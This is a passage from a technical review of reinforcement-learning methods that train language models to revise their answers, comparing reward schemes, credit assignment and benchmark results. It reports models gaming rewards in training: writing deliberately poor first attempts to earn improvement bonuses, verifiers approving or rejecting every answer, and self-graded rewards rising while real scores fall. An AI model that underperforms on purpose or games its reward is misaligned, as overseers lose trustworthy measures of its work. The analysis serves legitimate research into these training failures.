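| DeepSeek-Coder | Turn-RL | 36.4% | 55.4% | +19.0 |
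| DeepSeek-Coder | CoCoS | 48.2% | 60.4% | +12.2 |

The most convincing result is for Qwen, which with CoCoS repaired 55 programs and broke 9, a net gain of 9.2 points with a 95% margin of error of about 3 points. A fine-tuned version with a separate corrector model repaired about as many, 56, but broke 31. CoCoS's advantage over that method in Δ came from breaking fewer correct programs.

The low starting scores make the rest of the improvement look larger than it is. Qwen's first attempts rose by 36 points during training but ended only 1.2 points above those of the original model when it was given three examples. Compared with that baseline, CoCoS improved second attempts by 9.6 points, and nearly all of that gain came from revision.

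Llama showed the opposite pattern. Its first attempts improved greatly, even compared with the original model, but revision added only 2.2 points. The paper's summary cites an improvement of 35.8 points on MBPP over the baselines. That number matches CoCoS's second-attempt lead over a Llama model fine-tuned on examples of one and two attempts, which scored 23.6% on its second attempts. Better first attempts account for 34.0 of those points, so the headline figure is very little evidence of self-correction.

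The paper's text also reports a Δ of 12.2 points for Llama and calls it the highest on MBPP. Both of its tables list 12.2 for DeepSeek-Coder and 2.2 for Llama. Even for DeepSeek-Coder, 12.2 isn't the highest, since Turn-RL gained 19.0.

Turn-RL had a larger Δ than CoCoS, but its first attempts were 11.8 points less accurate and its second attempts were 5.0 points less accurate. It repaired 31% of its wrong answers, against 25% for CoCoS. If the CoCoS model had repaired wrong answers and spoiled correct ones at Turn-RL's rates, its Δ would still have been only about 15.1 points, because more of its first attempts were already correct. A little over half of the difference in Δ therefore comes from Turn-RL's lower starting accuracy. That lower accuracy may also explain some of Turn-RL's higher repair rate, because a model that misses easier problems has easier mistakes to fix.

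On ODEX, a set of 439 Python problems that the models had not trained on, Turn-RL lowered the accuracy of Qwen's first attempts from 21.2% in the starting model to 10.9%, while raising that of second attempts from 20.5% to 24.6%. Its Δ of 13.6 points was more than twice the 5.9 points of CoCoS, but CoCoS was more accurate at both attempts (23.0% and 28.9%). Turn-RL never trained first attempts directly. They got worse because updates to second attempts changed the shared weights. First-attempt degradation can therefore happen without cross-turn credit, and it can't be detected from a large Δ alone.

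CoCoS's gains were smaller on HumanEval, at 3.0 points (5 programs) for Qwen, 5.5 points (9 programs) for Llama and 2.4 points (4 programs) for DeepSeek-Coder. DeepSeek-Coder's 12.2-point gain on MBPP carried over only weakly, and Turn-RL gave it the same 2.4-point gain on HumanEval with slightly better accuracy at both attempts.

The published repairs include some real corrections. In one, the task was to add up amicable numbers (pairs in which each number equals the sum of the other's proper divisors). The first program added the divisor sums of every number, and the second added only numbers that belong to such a pair. Another repair only changed a function's name to the one used in the tests. The prompt lists those tests, so the model could find this error by rereading the prompt, without understanding the problem any better.

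The revisions also didn't depend much on the wording of the request. When Cho and colleagues replaced the training instruction with five rephrased versions, Qwen's Δ fell from 9.2 to 7.2 points, and the three models' second-attempt accuracy fell by an average of 0.8 points. Qwen's accuracy also kept rising beyond the two attempts covered in training.

The main tables omit SCoRe because its Stage I failed on these models. So CoCoS works on models where the Stage I penalty didn't, but the results don't show which method would improve self-correction more in a model that can learn from both.

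### Rewarding progress within a single answer

A bonus can reward improvement within a model's reasoning as well as between two finished answers. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering, and may change direction several times. In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) reward each stretch of this reasoning for how much it raises the model's chance of success. One of them, Aviral Kumar, is also the first author of the SCoRe paper.

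Their method, MRT, splits the reasoning into segments at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". To estimate the chance of success at the end of a segment, it cuts off the reasoning there, tells the model that time is up, and checks several immediate answers. If c is the text before a segment z, and J is the share of those answers that are right, then

progress of z = J(after c and z) − J(after c)

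A segment that raises the share of right answers from 30% to 50% earns a bonus of 0.2 times a coefficient, on top of the reward for the final answer. It can earn this bonus without improving on the previous solution, for example by trying an approach that fails but helps the model find the right answer. Qu and colleagues contrast this with SCoRe, which they consider too quick to commit to answers because it rewards every attempt for its own correctness.

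This form of bonus gives the model little reason to start badly. In the formal objective, an earlier checkpoint writes the text before each segment, so the bonus doesn't reinforce that text. J(after c) is fixed when the model writes the segment and acts as a baseline, like r1 in SCoRe. But SCoRe's bonus adds more weight to r2, which the model already earns, whereas MRT adds a reward for being able to answer correctly if the reasoning stopped now. When the progress is summed over a whole answer, the intermediate values cancel as potentials do, leaving the chance of success at the end minus the chance before any reasoning, which poor early reasoning can't lower.

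In the reinforcement-learning version, the model writes part of its reasoning and stops at a random point. From there, it answers immediately in some samples and keeps reasoning in others. The algorithm compares rewards within the group and reinforces further reasoning if it earns more than stopping. A poor beginning would affect both kinds of sample.

Qu and colleagues had seen the need for this when they examined DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model. On problems where the model used more than 40 segments, its accuracy often did not improve with further reasoning and sometimes fell. Taking a majority vote after fewer segments worked better.

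They trained two smaller models with MRT and with ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Final-answer reward only | MRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 54.5% | 55.0% | 55.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.9% | 46.0% | 47.1% |

Qu and colleagues correctly describe the improvement as two to three times that of ordinary training, but it amounts to about one percentage point in each case. They report that MRT needed 1.2 to 1.6 times fewer tokens than ordinary training to reach the same accuracy. However, MRT uses more computation during training, and they didn't compare the methods at equal total computation.

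The token savings fit the bonus's purpose of discouraging reasoning that doesn't help. They are not direct evidence of self-correction, because the study doesn't count how often the model replaced a wrong intermediate answer with a right one, or a right one with a wrong one.

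## PAG: revising only when the model judges its answer wrong

In SCoRe and CoCoS, the model attempts every problem twice, even when its first answer is right. In PAG (Policy as Generative Verifier), which Jiang and colleagues developed at Tsinghua University and ByteDance, the model checks its answer and revises it only if it judges the answer wrong. PAG's final answers were about one percentage point more accurate than those from plain two-attempt training. But the check can also collapse, with the model approving every answer or rejecting every answer.

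### Three steps, each with its own reward

The model writes a first attempt, then receives a fixed instruction to check the solution step by step, explain any mistake, and end with either "The answer is correct" or "The answer is wrong". If the verdict is "correct", the first answer is final. If it is "wrong", the model receives another instruction to write a correct solution, with its first attempt and verification still in context.

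During training, an answer earns a reward of 1 if the checker marks it right, and a verdict earns 1 if it agrees with the checker. The second answer also earns the progress bonus α(r2 − r1), with α = 1.

| First answer | Verdict | Second answer | First answer's reward | Verdict's reward | Second answer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | "Correct" | None | 1 | 1 | None |
| Right | "Wrong" | Right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
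| Right | "Wrong" | Wrong | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | "Correct" | None | 0 | 0 | None |
| Wrong | "Wrong" | Right | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong | "Wrong" | Wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 |

PAG assigns credit per turn, so each of the three texts is credited only with its own reward. It trains the model with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy gradient method that limits how far one batch can change the model. PPO also uses a second network, the critic, to predict rewards as a baseline. PAG normalizes the advantages of answers and verdicts separately, so the spread of rewards in one role does not affect the scale of updates in the other.

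*Self-rewarding correction for mathematical reasoning* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made revision conditional on a verdict before PAG did. It first fine-tuned a model on its own episodes of answering, judging and correcting, then used reinforcement learning to reward the final answer. Some examples had a correct first answer, a mistaken verdict of "wrong" and a correct second answer, which gave the model practice in answering correctly even after wrongly rejecting a correct answer. *S²R* (2025) also begins with fine-tuning, but PAG skips this stage and trains an ordinary instruction-following model directly.

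### Accuracy against plain training and SCoRe

The main comparison uses MATH500, a set of 500 MATH test problems, and averages results over 32 sampled responses per problem. "Single attempt" means training on first answers only.

| Model | Training | First attempt | Final answer | Δ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 53.2% | 52.4% | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Single attempt | 61.6% | 62.4% | +0.8 |
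| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Plain two-attempt | 62.1% | 64.0% | +1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SCoRe, re-implemented | 61.9% | 63.9% | +2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | PAG | 62.2% | 65.2% | +3.0 |
| Llama3-8B | None | 28.7% | 26.6% | −2.1 |
| Llama3-8B | Single attempt | 32.4% | 32.4% | 0.0 |
| Llama3-8B | Plain two-attempt | 33.3% | 35.4% | +2.1 |
| Llama3-8B | SCoRe, re-implemented | 32.0% | 35.2% | +3.2 |
| Llama3-8B | Self-rewarding correction | 25.0% | 29.4% | +4.4 |
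| Llama3-8B | PAG | 35.1% | 36.7% | +1.6 |

SCoRe did not beat plain two-attempt training on final accuracy for either model. On Llama, its Δ was 1.1 points larger, but only because its first attempts were 1.3 points worse. Self-rewarding correction had the largest Δ in the table but the lowest final accuracy of any trained model. Its first attempts were worse than the untrained model's, possibly because of fine-tuning, which Xiong and colleagues found can slightly hurt first answers.

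PAG had the best final accuracy on both models. On Qwen, nearly all of its 1.2-point lead over plain training came from revision. On Llama, although PAG was designed to improve self-correction, its lead came from first attempts that were 1.8 points more accurate than plain training's, while its revisions added 0.5 points less than plain training's did.

Averaging 32 responses removes most of the randomness of sampling, leaving a standard error of at most 0.4 points per score, but it does not reduce variation between training runs. The tables have no error bars, and a lead of 1.2 points on 500 problems is a difference of six problems.

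The SCoRe results need more caution, because Google DeepMind had released no official code and Jiang and colleagues wrote their own version. They used a bonus multiplier of 1, while Kumar and colleagues used 10, although Jiang and colleagues also tried 5 and 10 and found that neither helped. More importantly, their list of training settings gives a KL coefficient of 0, with no separate entry for SCoRe's Stage I. If Stage I ran without a penalty on first attempts, the experiment left out that stage's defining constraint. Abbasloo and Cheng kept the penalty in their version. Before training, Jiang and colleagues' models also lost much less accuracy when revising than Gemini did, so there was less for SCoRe to recover.

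On the larger Qwen2.5-7B, SCoRe did slightly better than plain training. The last column averages scores on MATH500, MinervaMath (a set of university-level science problems), and two years of the AIME competition.

| Training | MATH500, first → final | MinervaMath, first → final | AIME 2024, first → final | AIME 2025, first → final | Average, first → final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 → 76.1 | 35.9 → 35.6 | 11.1 → 11.8 | 7.6 → 7.8 | 32.7 → 32.8 |
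| Single attempt | 79.5 → 80.2 | 36.5 → 37.1 | 13.2 → 14.1 | 9.6 → 10.6 | 34.7 → 35.5 |
| Plain two-attempt | 80.0 → 81.2 | 35.3 → 35.4 | 15.8 → 17.3 | 11.9 → 13.8 | 35.8 → 36.9 |
| SCoRe, re-implemented | 79.5 → 81.5 | 36.7 → 37.7 | 13.1 → 16.6 | 10.0 → 14.0 | 34.8 → 37.4 |
| PAG | 80.3 → 82.3 | 37.0 → 37.2 | 16.6 → 18.4 | 11.4 → 15.1 | 36.3 → 38.3 |

SCoRe's average final accuracy was 0.5 points higher than plain training's, but its first-attempt accuracy was 1.0 point lower. PAG again had the highest average final accuracy. The paper claims that PAG had the highest final accuracy on every dataset, but its table shows SCoRe ahead on MinervaMath, 37.7% to 37.2%.

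### What a high answer change ratio means here

Jiang and colleagues cite the answer change ratio as evidence that PAG avoids behavior collapse. The ratio stayed high throughout PAG's training, whereas it fell under plain two-attempt training. They say that the baseline multi-turn methods as a group, here plain training and SCoRe, quickly plateau while the model learns to make superficial revisions.

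The ratio doesn't measure quite the same behavior in all three methods. Plain training and SCoRe produce a second attempt for every problem, but PAG produces one only after the model has declared its answer wrong. The next instruction restates that verdict, so repeating the answer would contradict what the model has just written. If the ratio counts only problems with a second attempt, PAG's figure comes from a selected set where most first answers are wrong. If it counts all problems, it can't exceed the share of answers that the model rejects. Either way, one would expect a high ratio from a verifier that rejects a fair number of answers.

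A fairer comparison would use the repair and spoil rates over all problems. Without them, Δ is the best available measure, and the methods differ much less in Δ than in change ratio. On Qwen, PAG gained 3.0 points and plain training gained 1.9 despite its falling ratio, so the few changes plain training still made were useful on balance.

### Why the gate helps, and how the verifier can collapse

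The verifier's results on the model's own MATH500 answers help to explain what the gate does.

| Model | Verdicts that were right | Right answers approved | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 30.3% | 52.9% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SCoRe | 8.2% | 14.3% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, PAG | 81.7% | 91.2% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 47.5% | 57.8% | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SCoRe | 62.5% | 74.6% | 15.2% |
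| Qwen2.5-7B, PAG | 90.7% | 94.2% | 76.4% |

The improvement over the untrained models is probably smaller than it looks. Guessing at random would approve half of the right answers and reject half of the wrong ones, so the last two columns would add up to 100%. They add up to 57% for the untrained 1.5B model and 15% after SCoRe, most likely because these models often failed to end with either of the required sentences, which counts as a mistake regardless of their verdict. Still, PAG's verifiers learned more than the required format. On a RewardBench test of mathematical judgment, the 7B model scored 86.6%, compared with 76.3% for an early-2024 version of GPT-4.

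Combining these rates with first-attempt accuracy shows where the 1.5B model's answers go, in percent of all problems:

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 56.7 | 5.5 | 62.2 |
| First answer wrong | 12.9 | 24.9 | 37.8 |

Only 18% of the rejected answers were right, so a model that copied its first attempt would be right on only that share of the problems it has to revise, compared with 62% if it had to revise every answer. This suggests that the gate helps by removing most of the reward for copying at the second attempt, although Jiang and colleagues don't explain it this way.

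In an ablation that kept the verification step but made the model revise every answer, the change ratio fell rapidly, as in plain training, so writing out a check was not enough to prevent collapse.

But a model can also avoid revising by approving every answer. On the test problems, this would make 62.2% of the 1.5B model's verdicts right and 80.3% of the 7B model's, so the incentive to do it grows as first answers improve. The trained verifiers didn't approve everything, and the 7B model rejected a larger share of its wrong answers than the 1.5B model did, even though it had fewer of them.

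The verdict's separate reward seems to be what prevents this. In another ablation, only the last text in each episode earned a reward, and earlier texts shared the credit. The verifier then learned to approve everything, and final accuracy became identical to first-attempt accuracy. The payoffs explain why:

| First answer | Average reward for approving | Average reward for rejecting |
|---|---|---|
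| Right | 1 | Share of right answers that survive revision |
| Wrong | 0 | Share of wrong answers that revision repairs |

These are the same payoffs as for copying and revising when only r2 counts. For a verifier that can't tell right answers from wrong ones, approving everything is therefore safer as long as revision lowers accuracy, as it did for untrained Qwen. The gate alone had only moved the collapse from the second attempt to the verdict, so the project page's claim that selective revision eliminates "the root cause of collapse" is too strong.

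The verifier collapsed in the opposite direction, and came to reject every answer, when Jiang and colleagues restored the rewards for all three texts but let advantages pass between them. They explain that a wrong verdict could then receive credit from the answer that followed it.

This incentive can be strong, even if we ignore the bonus. Assume that revision preserves 90% of right answers and repairs 20% of wrong ones. With full cross-turn credit, the model earns 1 for approving a right answer and an average of 0.9 for rejecting it. It earns 0 for approving a wrong answer and an average of 1.2 for rejecting it, which is 1 for the verdict plus 0.2 for possible repairs. The model should then reject any answer it is less than 92% sure of. With per-turn credit, the threshold is 50%.

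First attempts got worse when they were rewarded for the verdict that followed instead of having a reward of their own. A nonsensical answer is easy to recognize as wrong, so the model could earn the verdict's reward by answering badly. Jiang and colleagues report that it produced arbitrary first answers and nearly always judged them wrong. They also write that the share of wrong answers it rejected fell to 0, which must be a slip, since rejecting everything would put that share at 100%. First attempts also degraded in CoCoS, where the incentive was a bonus for improvement rather than a reward for the verdict.

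### When no answer key is available

PAG's verdict reward requires reference answers during training, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Two later experiments show what can happen without such answers.

Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, trained Llama-3.2-3B with PAG's workflow but treated the most common of the model's own answers as correct. The verifier came to reject almost every answer. Final accuracy fell from around 45% to nearly zero, and first-attempt accuracy collapsed afterward. This happened even with per-turn credit, so per-turn credit doesn't guarantee a stable verifier.

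They blame the training data. Solutions that reach the majority answer resemble each other, while wrong ones vary widely, so the model learned the features of wrong answers and stopped recognizing right ones. The proportion of wrong solutions may also matter. *Critique to Verify* (2025) reports reward hacking (raising the reward without doing the task better) when about 75% of a verifier's training examples were wrong solutions. But PAG improved Llama3-8B even though 71% of that model's test answers were wrong at the start, so imbalance can't be the whole explanation.

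Pan and colleagues' own method trains on equal numbers of majority and minority answers and didn't collapse. It also replaces PPO with GRPO, so it's unclear from the comparison which change prevented the collapse. On Qwen3-1.7B, the method scored 69.0% on MATH500 at the first attempt and 71.9% after revision. When they left the verifier untrained, it scored 64.6% both before and after revision.

A verifier trained with no outside label can instead drift toward approving too much. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) had a model grade its own responses to detailed instructions and used the grades as its reward. Without safeguards, the model began to approve nearly everything. Its measured reward rose while its score on IFEval, an instruction-following test with rule-based grading, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps. In PAG, approving a wrong answer earns no reward because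 the checker scores the verdict.

### The bonus and the separate normalization

Neither of PAG's two refinements to the rewards had much effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Progress bonus | Separate normalization | First attempt | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Yes | No | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| No | Yes | 61.8% | 64.7% |
| Yes | Yes | 62.2% | 65.2% |

Jiang and colleagues argue that the two refinements work only when combined, because normalizing answers and verdicts together can weaken the bonus. But the pair adds only 0.5 points, or two to three problems, and a second training run could easily reverse that gain. The version with neither beat plain two-attempt training by 0.7 points.

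The small effect is consistent with the derivation for SCoRe, in which a bonus with α = 1 only doubles the weight on the second answer's reward.

### How much does the second attempt repair?

Both models were much better at detecting wrong answers than at fixing them. For the 1.5B model, revision raised accuracy on the rejected answers from 18% to 28%, a net gain of 3.0 points across all answers. The repairs alone added between 3.0 points, if revision spoiled no right answers, and 8.5 points, if it spoiled every right answer the model had rejected. The model therefore repaired between 12% and 34% of the wrong answers it had rejected. The same calculation for the 7B model on MATH500 gives a repair rate of 13% to 44%.

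The published examples suggest that the model often notices an error by solving the problem again. One problem asks for the remainder when 129³⁴ + 96³⁸ is divided by 11. The first attempt took the remainder of 8² to be 10 instead of 9 and ended with 6. During verification, the model recomputed the powers, got 9, and judged the answer wrong without identifying the faulty step. Its second attempt also gave 9. In another example, about a coin-tossing game, the model likewise derived the right answer by a different route during verification, then gave it in the second attempt. Both count as repairs, but the verification already contained the right answer.

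This makes the verification partly an extra attempt. PAG writes two texts for every problem and a third for about 30% of them, while plain two-attempt training always writes two. Jiang and colleagues therefore also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with three plain attempts. Final accuracy rose from 64.0% with two attempts to 64.5% with three, which reduced PAG's lead from 1.2 points to 0.7, though PAG wrote fewer texts than the three-attempt version.

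When PAG's model skipped the verifier and revised every answer, as SCoRe does, its accuracy approached that of full PAG over more attempts. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the training rather than from checking answers before revising them. Training the verifier alone also improved both first and final answers, perhaps because checking solutions is itself practice in mathematics.

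In a comparison with majority voting, eight solutions with one round of correction each beat a much larger set of independent solutions, and Jiang and colleagues report a fourfold gain in efficiency. Majority voting improves very slowly once there are many samples, so even a small advantage in accuracy can mean a large gain in efficiency.

*ReVISE* (2025), another method in which the model decides whether to revise, provides more direct evidence that a first attempt helps the second. Refining the first answer worked better than discarding it and starting again. But the fresh answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.7, while the refinements used greedy decoding, so part of the difference may come from the decoding method.

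## Training with feedback: "try again", chart rendering and a proof checker

SCoRe, CoCoS and PAG train a model that must judge for itself whether its first answer was wrong. In other experiments, the model gets outside feedback, either a message that its answer failed, an image of the chart its code drew, or a proof checker's error report. These experiments no longer involve intrinsic self-correction, but they help to test explanations of behavior collapse. If models repeat their answers only because they can't tell which ones to change, feedback should stop the repetition.

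### Why a failed answer isn't worth copying

Chung, Du and Fu (2025), in *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, gave a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, one to five attempts at each problem and told it how many remained. After a wrong answer, they told it that the answer was wrong and that it should try alternatives. An episode ended as soon as the model answered correctly. The reward was +1 for a right answer on any attempt, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the required format, and −1 otherwise, with no bonus for improvement and no deduction for using more attempts.

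Under these rules, every second attempt follows a wrong answer, so copying the first answer always fails. The model also can't spoil a right answer, because it never has to revise one. In SCoRe's episodes, by contrast, copying a right answer earned the full reward. Chung and colleagues say this difference is why SCoRe needs two stages to prevent collapse, while they could use ordinary PPO.

Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, their model got 45.6% of problems right with one attempt, 52.5% with two and 53.8% with four. The same model trained on single attempts improved only from 42.3% to 43.2% with a second attempt. The second attempt therefore solved roughly 13% of the problems their model had failed on the first, compared with under 2% for the model trained on single attempts.

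These scores aren't comparable with SCoRe's, because the test also stops at the first right answer, as in Huang and colleagues' runs with the answer key. The evidence that this training improves first answers is much weaker. With one attempt, the model beat the single-attempt version on two small competition tests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, but did worse on the much larger MATH500 and OlympiadBench.

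The paper is unclear about whether failures before a success reduce the reward. Its formula adds up the rewards from all attempts, which would subtract 0.5 for each failure and give a total of 0.5 for success at the second attempt. But according to the text, early failures are not penalized, which suggests a single reward for the whole episode.

### Repeating the same wrong answer five times

The small gain of the single-attempt model suggests that feedback during testing isn't enough if the model never trained with it. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on single attempts, then gave it up to five turns per problem, telling it whenever its answer was wrong. On nearly 70% of the problems it never solved, the model gave exactly the same wrong answer all five times.

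They also compared published models before and after single-attempt reinforcement learning, and the share of distinct answers fell in every pair. It fell from 78.0% to 65.7% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 38.0% to 15.4% for a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model.

Their explanation is that training on single attempts concentrates the model's probability on a few answers. If q(y) is the probability of answer y, two independent answers agree with probability

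Σ q(y)² ≥ exp(−H)

where H is the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how spread out it is. A model that puts 90% of its probability on one answer will repeat itself at least 81% of the time.

This argument covers only a model that ignores the feedback. A model that uses it can at least rule out the answer that failed. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 10% of the time. Excluding that wrong answer raises the chance of the right one to 0.10 ÷ 0.40, or 25%, even if the model cannot locate its mistake. Success after "try again" can therefore come from elimination as well as from finding an error.

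### Training with "try again"

Liu and colleagues call their method UFO, for "unary feedback as observation". "Unary" means the feedback has only one possible message, a request to try again, which the model sees after every wrong answer. The model's input also contains all its earlier attempts. The method needs only problems with known answers, so it works with ordinary single-answer datasets. Their main runs used PPO on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with up to five turns per problem.

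The reward for an episode has two parts:

R = γⁿ − λ × (1 − E/T)

The model receives the first part of the reward only if it answers correctly, and n is the turn at which it does so. In the experiments γ is 0.5, so a correct answer earns 0.5 at the first turn, 0.25 at the second and about 0.03 at the fifth. The second part penalizes repetition. T is the number of turns in the episode, E is the number of different answers, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is zero for five different answers and 0.8λ for five identical ones.

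The table compares single-attempt training with UFO. All models trained on problems derived from MATH, and the scores are success rates with up to five attempts per problem. TheoremQA tests the use of mathematical theorems, MMLU covers general knowledge, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | MATH-derived problems | TheoremQA | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.8 → 83.6% | 20.1 → 26.8% | 43.8 → 60.9% | 22.7 → 27.3% |
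| Qwen2.5-3B | 79.7 → 88.5% | 32.0 → 40.8% | 66.8 → 85.2% | 50.1 → 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.1 → 93.0% | 33.6 → 42.1% | 73.4 → 80.5% | 50.8 → 56.9% |
| Llama3.2-1B | 53.9 → 64.8% | 21.1 → 26.8% | 57.8 → 66.4% | 20.3 → 26.6% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 86.7 → 92.2% | 24.2 → 32.0% | 71.1 → 82.8% | 46.9 → 50.8% |

On the MATH-derived problems, the gains range from 5.5 to 10.9 points. The paper's headline figure of up to 14% comes from comparing two runs over the course of training. With only one attempt, models trained on one, five or ten turns performed about equally well, but the gap widened as the test allowed more attempts. With five attempts, training on ten turns brought no significant gain over training on five.

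The message itself also helped. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with a blank prompt, peak success was lower, and they put the message's advantage at over 8%. In principle the message was redundant, because the episode would have ended if the model's last answer had been right.

### Paying for early success or for late improvement

UFO's decay and SCoRe's progress bonus both depend on when the model gets the answer right, but they create opposite incentives. The table gives the total reward for an episode with two attempts. The last column assumes that the first attempt gets full credit for the bonus, which SCoRe prevents by assigning credit per turn, and that a correct first answer stays correct. The decay column omits the repetition penalty.

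| Episode | Multi-attempt reward | Decay, γ = 0.5 | Progress bonus, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at the first attempt | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Wrong, then right | 1 | 0.25 | 11 |
| Wrong both times | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

With decay, a right first answer earns twice as much as a correction, so a model can't gain by withholding a right answer on its first attempt. Under the multi-attempt reward, the two earn the same, but a right first answer still has the higher expected reward unless the model is certain to correct a wrong one. With the bonus, a correction earns more than five times as much as a right first answer.

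Both schemes change how much weight training gives to second attempts. Decay reduces it, which also weakens the incentive to learn repair. After a wrong first answer, a correct second answer earns 0.25 more reward than a wrong one with decay, and 11 more with the bonus.

In an ablation, Liu and colleagues compared their reward, which halves each turn, with one that falls by 0.2 per turn and one that stays at 1. Success rates were similar for all three, but the halving reward reduced the average number of actions per episode by roughly 10%.

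The effect of the repetition penalty is harder to determine because the study doesn't compare runs with and without it. The share of non-repeated answers in validation rose from 80% to over 90% during training, but better first answers would also raise this share, since an episode that succeeds at once contains no repetition.

### DRIFT and guessing by elimination

UFO is slow to train because the model has to write new five-turn episodes before each update. *DRIFT* (Mu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has the model write all the episodes once, before training, and then uses supervised fine-tuning. It gives each episode a score R, using a decaying reward and a repetition penalty like UFO's, and weights the episode in proportion to exp(R/β). With β = 0.1, as in the paper, raising R by 0.1 multiplies an episode's weight by 2.7.

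They train the model only on the last answer of each episode. In a successful episode, all the earlier answers are wrong, and giving them the same large weight as the last one would teach the model to reproduce them. Training on every answer did lower accuracy on MATH500.

DRIFT learns from the mistakes of the untrained model, as Pair-SFT did, so it might suffer from the same distribution shift. Mu and colleagues generated new episodes partway through training, which brought a modest gain. The table gives average success with up to five attempts for models trained on mathematics.

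| Training | Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-3B, general | Llama3.1-8B, mathematics | Llama3.1-8B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 57.9% | 32.3% | 63.8% |
| Single attempts (PPO) | 44.6% | 57.9% | 37.5% | 65.7% |
| SCoRe, two attempts | 46.9% | 67.9% | 38.0% | 67.8% |
| UFO, five attempts | 48.5% | 71.8% | 39.9% | 72.3% |
| DRIFT, five attempts | 49.5% | 71.5% | 41.2% | 70.1% |

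DRIFT roughly matched UFO. Over all six benchmarks, it scored 0.3 points higher on Qwen and 0.5 points lower on Llama. It took about as long to train as ordinary fine-tuning. SCoRe scored lower than both, but it had been trained on two attempts and the test allowed five.

UFO's lead over single-attempt training was much larger on the general benchmarks (13.9 points on Qwen and 6.6 on Llama) than in mathematics (3.9 and 2.4). Mu and colleagues take the general results as evidence that the models learned to respond to negative feedback and could do so outside mathematics. But those benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the researchers also note that models, especially Llama, can guess by elimination because UFO suppresses repeated answers.

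Such a score is weak evidence of reasoning on multiple-choice questions. With four options, as in MMLU and GPQA, a model that guessed without ever repeating an answer would always succeed by the fourth attempt. At least one of five independent random guesses would be correct 76% of the time. UFO-trained Qwen2.5-3B scored below that on GPQA, with 71.2% in this study and 52.3% in that of Liu and colleagues. So the models must still have repeated many failed answers, unless many attempts failed because of formatting errors. The mathematics results are better evidence of useful revision, because ruling out one number leaves many others.

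### Charts: one first attempt, eight revisions

A rendered chart gives the model more information than the instruction "try again". In *MM-ReCoder*, researchers at Brown University and Amazon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Python code that reproduces a chart. After the first attempt, the model sees the image its code produced, or the error message if the program crashed, and writes a second version. Every chart gets a second attempt, including those the first program reproduced well, so training can still reward the model for copying its first program.

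Models without this training seemed to benefit from the feedback, but Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose by 1.5 points at the second attempt only because more of its programs ran. On charts that rendered both times, its score fell by 1.0 point.

The researchers compared two ways of sampling episodes for GRPO, which scores each sample relative to the others in its group. In joint training, the model writes eight complete episodes for a chart, and both attempts in an episode receive credit for its reward. In shared-first-attempt training, the model writes one first attempt and then eight revisions of it, and is updated only on the revisions. The current model still writes the first attempt, so the revisions respond to its current mistakes.

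For joint training, the reward could include credit for the first attempt and a bonus for improvement:

R = R2 + γR1 + η × [1 if R2 > R1, otherwise 0]

R1 and R2 are chart scores between 0 and 1, and γ is the weight on the first attempt's score. The table gives results on the ChartMimic benchmark on a scale of 0 to 100, using an automatic score based on chart type, layout, text and color. "Change" covers only charts that rendered both times.

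| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Change | Charts improved | Charts worsened | Code repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, γ = 0, no bonus | 81.8 | 83.9 | +0.21 | 3.4% | 2.6% | 46.9% |
| Joint, γ = 0, bonus of 0.1 | 66.7 | 84.3 | +10.11 | 87.5% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Joint, γ = 0.5, bonus of 0.1 | 85.0 | 85.5 | −0.03 | 2.2% | 2.2% | 55.6% |
| Shared first attempt | 79.8 | 82.6 | +0.72 | 14.4% | 8.4% | 16.8% |
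| Shared, then joint (γ = 0, no bonus) | 83.7 | 86.0 | +0.55 | 12.1% | 8.2% | 21.6% |
| Joint, then shared | 83.6 | 85.0 | +0.02 | 2.9% | 2.7% | 46.7% |
| Shared, then joint (γ = 0.5, bonus of 0.1) | 83.7 | 83.5 | −0.03 | 1.8% | 2.7% | 81.1% |

Under plain joint training, the model repeated its code on nearly half of the charts, even though it had seen the result. Feedback therefore doesn't prevent collapse when the model also has to revise good answers.

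Adding the bonus produced by far the largest improvement from first to second attempt in the table, but nearly all of it is spurious. The model learned to write very poor first programs, over a third of which didn't run, and then replace them with good ones. Its second attempts scored only 0.4 points higher than without the bonus. Larger bonuses made second attempts worse, with scores of 83.2 at η = 0.3 and 77.7 at η = 0.5. Cho and colleagues also saw first attempts get worse in CoCoS, with a different kind of bonus and a much smaller drop.

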